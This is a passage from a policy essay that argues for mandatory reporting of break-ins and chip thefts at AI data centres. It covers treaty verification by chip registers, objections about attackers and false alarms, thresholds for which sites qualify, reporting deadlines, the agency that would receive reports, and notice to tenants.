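Stolen chips matter for a different reason to researchers who study how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system that would need little new technology. Countries would declare their data centres, count the AI chips in them and keep a register of each chip's owner and location. Inspectors would then visit and look for a random sample of the chips.

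This system works poorly if owners don't report thefts. An inspector who checks 100 of a site's 10,000 chips has about a 3% chance of picking one of the three stolen in the invented burglary. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find because they are hard to tell apart from other computers at a distance. A prompt theft report with serial numbers would allow the register to be corrected without waiting for an inspection to reveal the loss.

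A treaty could tolerate the loss of three chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sets the goal of detecting "many" advanced chips at undeclared locations, so small losses matter only if they add up, which they might. Experts estimate that thieves have stolen more than $100 million of data-centre components since June 2026. At $35,000 each, that would buy nearly 2,900 chips, more than half of the 5,000 in Scher and Thiergart's example of a cluster that could join others in a large training run. The true number is probably much lower, since thieves also take memory and other parts, but nobody can work it out without records of what they took.

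*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a chain of custody in which the last recorded holder is responsible for a chip that goes missing. An operator would have a strong reason to report a burglary quickly, because otherwise it might be suspected of smuggling. But an operator could also sell chips illegally and report a fake burglary to explain the missing chips, so an authority would need to check reports against police files and video.

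No such treaty exists, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that there is no political will yet for the treaty it proposes. Verification is therefore a weak reason to impose a reporting duty now. Still, a theft register takes little effort to keep and would be very hard to reconstruct ten years later.

### Four objections

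Nuclear plants have to report quickly partly because a successful attack could contaminate the surrounding area. A compute site has no radiological hazard, and most burglaries there cost only the owner money. But chemical plants and electricity companies have had reporting duties without any such hazard, and the harm from a compute site can also reach outsiders. Nobody can recall a stolen model once the thief has passed on copies. Outages can spread too. Montgomery cites an AWS failure in October 2025 that was only a configuration error and lasted less than a day, but may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. The lack of a radiological hazard is a good reason not to copy the nuclear rules in full, and to exempt halls that host nothing more sensitive than online shops, but it doesn't rule out a reporting duty limited to important sites.

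Reports could also help attackers. In written testimony published with that of Visner (2026), Algeier asked who would volunteer sensitive security information to the government if the public could then request it. He was discussing cyber threats, and Congress can exempt reports from such requests, as it did for CIRCIA. Preventing spies from stealing the reports is harder. In January 2024 hackers broke into the online system through which chemical sites had sent CISA their security plans. CISA found no evidence that they had taken anything, but a collection of reports on security weaknesses at the largest AI sites would be a tempting target.

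A first notification does not need to describe the weakness that let the intruder in. It can give the site, the time, what is missing and whether the intruder is still at large. The intruder already knows most of this. The operator can keep the detailed account on site for inspectors. The agency would then have less material to analyse centrally, which seems an acceptable trade-off.

Overlapping duties are a problem for some companies, such as a cleared cloud company with federal customers. Mayer told the subcommittee that Congress should align existing powers rather than add new, overlapping requirements. He was discussing supply-chain rules, but the argument applies here too. Yet an ordinary American data hall may not be covered by any of the overlapping rules. A single form that every agency accepts would deal with most of the duplication, much as electricity companies can use one form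 for two reports. Overlap is a much stronger objection in the EU, where extending the existing trigger for compromised physical access to cover private training sites would be better than creating a separate regime.

The most serious objection is that false alarms would overwhelm whoever receives them. Algeier's organisation warned that CISA's draft rule for CIRCIA would produce more information than the agency could process. Montgomery reports that CISA's own assessment found 40% of posts in key areas vacant, and cites press reports that the agency had cut the staff of the division that deals with industry by as much as 95%.

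Narrow triggers would limit the number of reports. If 200 sites qualified and each reported once a month, they would send 200 reports a month, or between six and seven a day. NASA's aviation scheme receives more than 10,000 a month. A small office with permanent staff could handle that workload, but it would have to stay open during government shutdowns, which have already interrupted CISA's work on data centres. If Congress required the reports without funding such an office, nobody would have time to read them.

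### Which sites, and which events

A threshold of 100 megawatts would cover the largest campuses and spare most small operators, but it would miss a smaller data hall that held a copy of the same model weights. It would also go out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a trend in which the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls to a third each year. On that trend, training that takes 100 megawatts today would take about 33 megawatts after one year and about 4 after three, even without more efficient chips.

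A second test would help by extending the duty to any hall that holds the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses. Operators often don't know what their tenants store, so the developer would have to tell the operator that the hall was covered, but not which model it held. Staff who learned this would know the hall was worth robbing, so the operator should limit who is told.

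The triggers for a report should be things a guard can see, such as a forced door to the server hall, an opened server, a broken seal, or a missing chip or drive. A trigger that depends on proof of harm would recreate the delay in the American rules. Failed attempts to enter the hall should count, but protests outside the gate should not. It is harder to decide whether suspicious activity should count. Nuclear plants reported it inconsistently until their regulator made reporting compulsory, but data centres attract many more curious photographers, so it would be reasonable to start with voluntary reports and review what comes in.

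Chip thefts from lorries need a separate provision because they involve no break-in at a site. The owner could report the stolen chips' serial numbers, which would fit Scher and Thiergart's advice to track chips rather than concentrate on buildings.

### Deadlines and the recipient

A workable set of deadlines might look like this:

| Event | Whom the operator tells after calling any emergency services | Deadline after discovery |
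|---|---|---|
| Armed attack or explosion | The authority and all tenants | One hour |
| Intruder opens a covered server, or a chip or drive is missing | The affected tenant; the authority | One hour; four hours |
| Forced entry elsewhere in the building, or a failed attempt to enter the hall | The authority | 24 hours |
| Door left open or badge lost, with no sign of an intruder | Nobody; the site records it in its own log | 24 hours |

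The nuclear deadline of 15 minutes seems too short for data centres, since few have armed guards who could act on a warning that quickly. In the invented burglary, the developer would hear by 03:00 instead of 08:00, and the authority by 06:00. For incidents in the first two rows, the operator would send a written follow-up within 60 days, stating the cause and the correction. Operators should also be able to withdraw a mistaken report by telephone, since a cautious guard will sometimes be wrong.

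No American agency is the obvious one to receive these reports. The FBI can investigate, and it has increased its outreach to data-centre owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026). But investigators often need to keep the facts of a case secret, even when other operators need a warning. CISA is better placed to warn them but is short of staff. Export-control officials need little beyond the serial numbers of stolen chips. The best arrangement is probably a single CISA telephone line, open day and night, with its own funding and instructions to pass every report to the FBI. If Congress won't pay for that, the reports should go to the FBI, which at least has agents who can visit the site.

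### Telling the tenant and the public

If lawmakers adopt only one of these measures, it should be the duty to tell the tenant, which may be the most valuable and needs no new government office. Only the developer can change its keys and check whether anyone reached the weights, and whether it is warned should not depend on how good a contract it negotiated. The duty would also override any confidentiality clause that stopped an operator from warning other tenants in the building, though the operator need not say whose servers the intruder opened. The police should be able to ask for a short delay, for example if they suspect one of the tenant's own employees.

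The authority could publish quarterly totals by region and type of incident, combining regions that have only a few sites. It should separate attempts from losses and state how many reports operators later withdrew. It should give the number of sites covered, because 20 intrusions at 50 sites would be much more worrying than 20 at 500. A table with almost no incidents would be useful too, provided inspectors had checked some of the sites' own logs.
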